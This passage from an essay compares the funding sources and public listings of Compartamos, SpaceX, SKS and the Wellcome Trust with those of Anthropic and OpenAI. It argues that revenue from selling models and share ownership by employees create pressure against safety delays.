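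Revenue let Compartamos operate without donors, but it also lost the people who might have objected to its prices. Starlink was a safer source of money for SpaceX's original mission, because selling internet access gave the company no reason to put off going to Mars. Most frontier labs have no such separate income. They make money by selling the same models they may have to hold back, so each delay for safety reduces the revenue meant to pay for safety work. The Wellcome Trust's income, by contrast, didn't depend on the outcome of the genome race.

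The listings also came at very different stages:

| Organization | Years from founding to listing | Finances at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Compartamos | 17 | Very profitable |
| SpaceX | 24 | Starlink profitable, AI division losing billions |
| Anthropic | 5 | Small operating loss, operations bringing in cash |
| OpenAI | About 11, if it lists in 2027 as planned | Burning about $40 billion a year |

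SpaceX had time to prove its rockets before public shareholders could judge them every quarter. SKS went public just before its industry's worst crisis, and its new shareholders bore much of the loss. Anthropic went public before any serious public disaster involving its models. If one happens, employees who own shares will have a financial reason to play it down.

OpenAI may have to go public while its losses are still large, which would leave it less able to set its own terms than Anthropic was. Investors have already used its need for money to demand a change in its structure, and the Foundation's power over the board would be an obvious next question.
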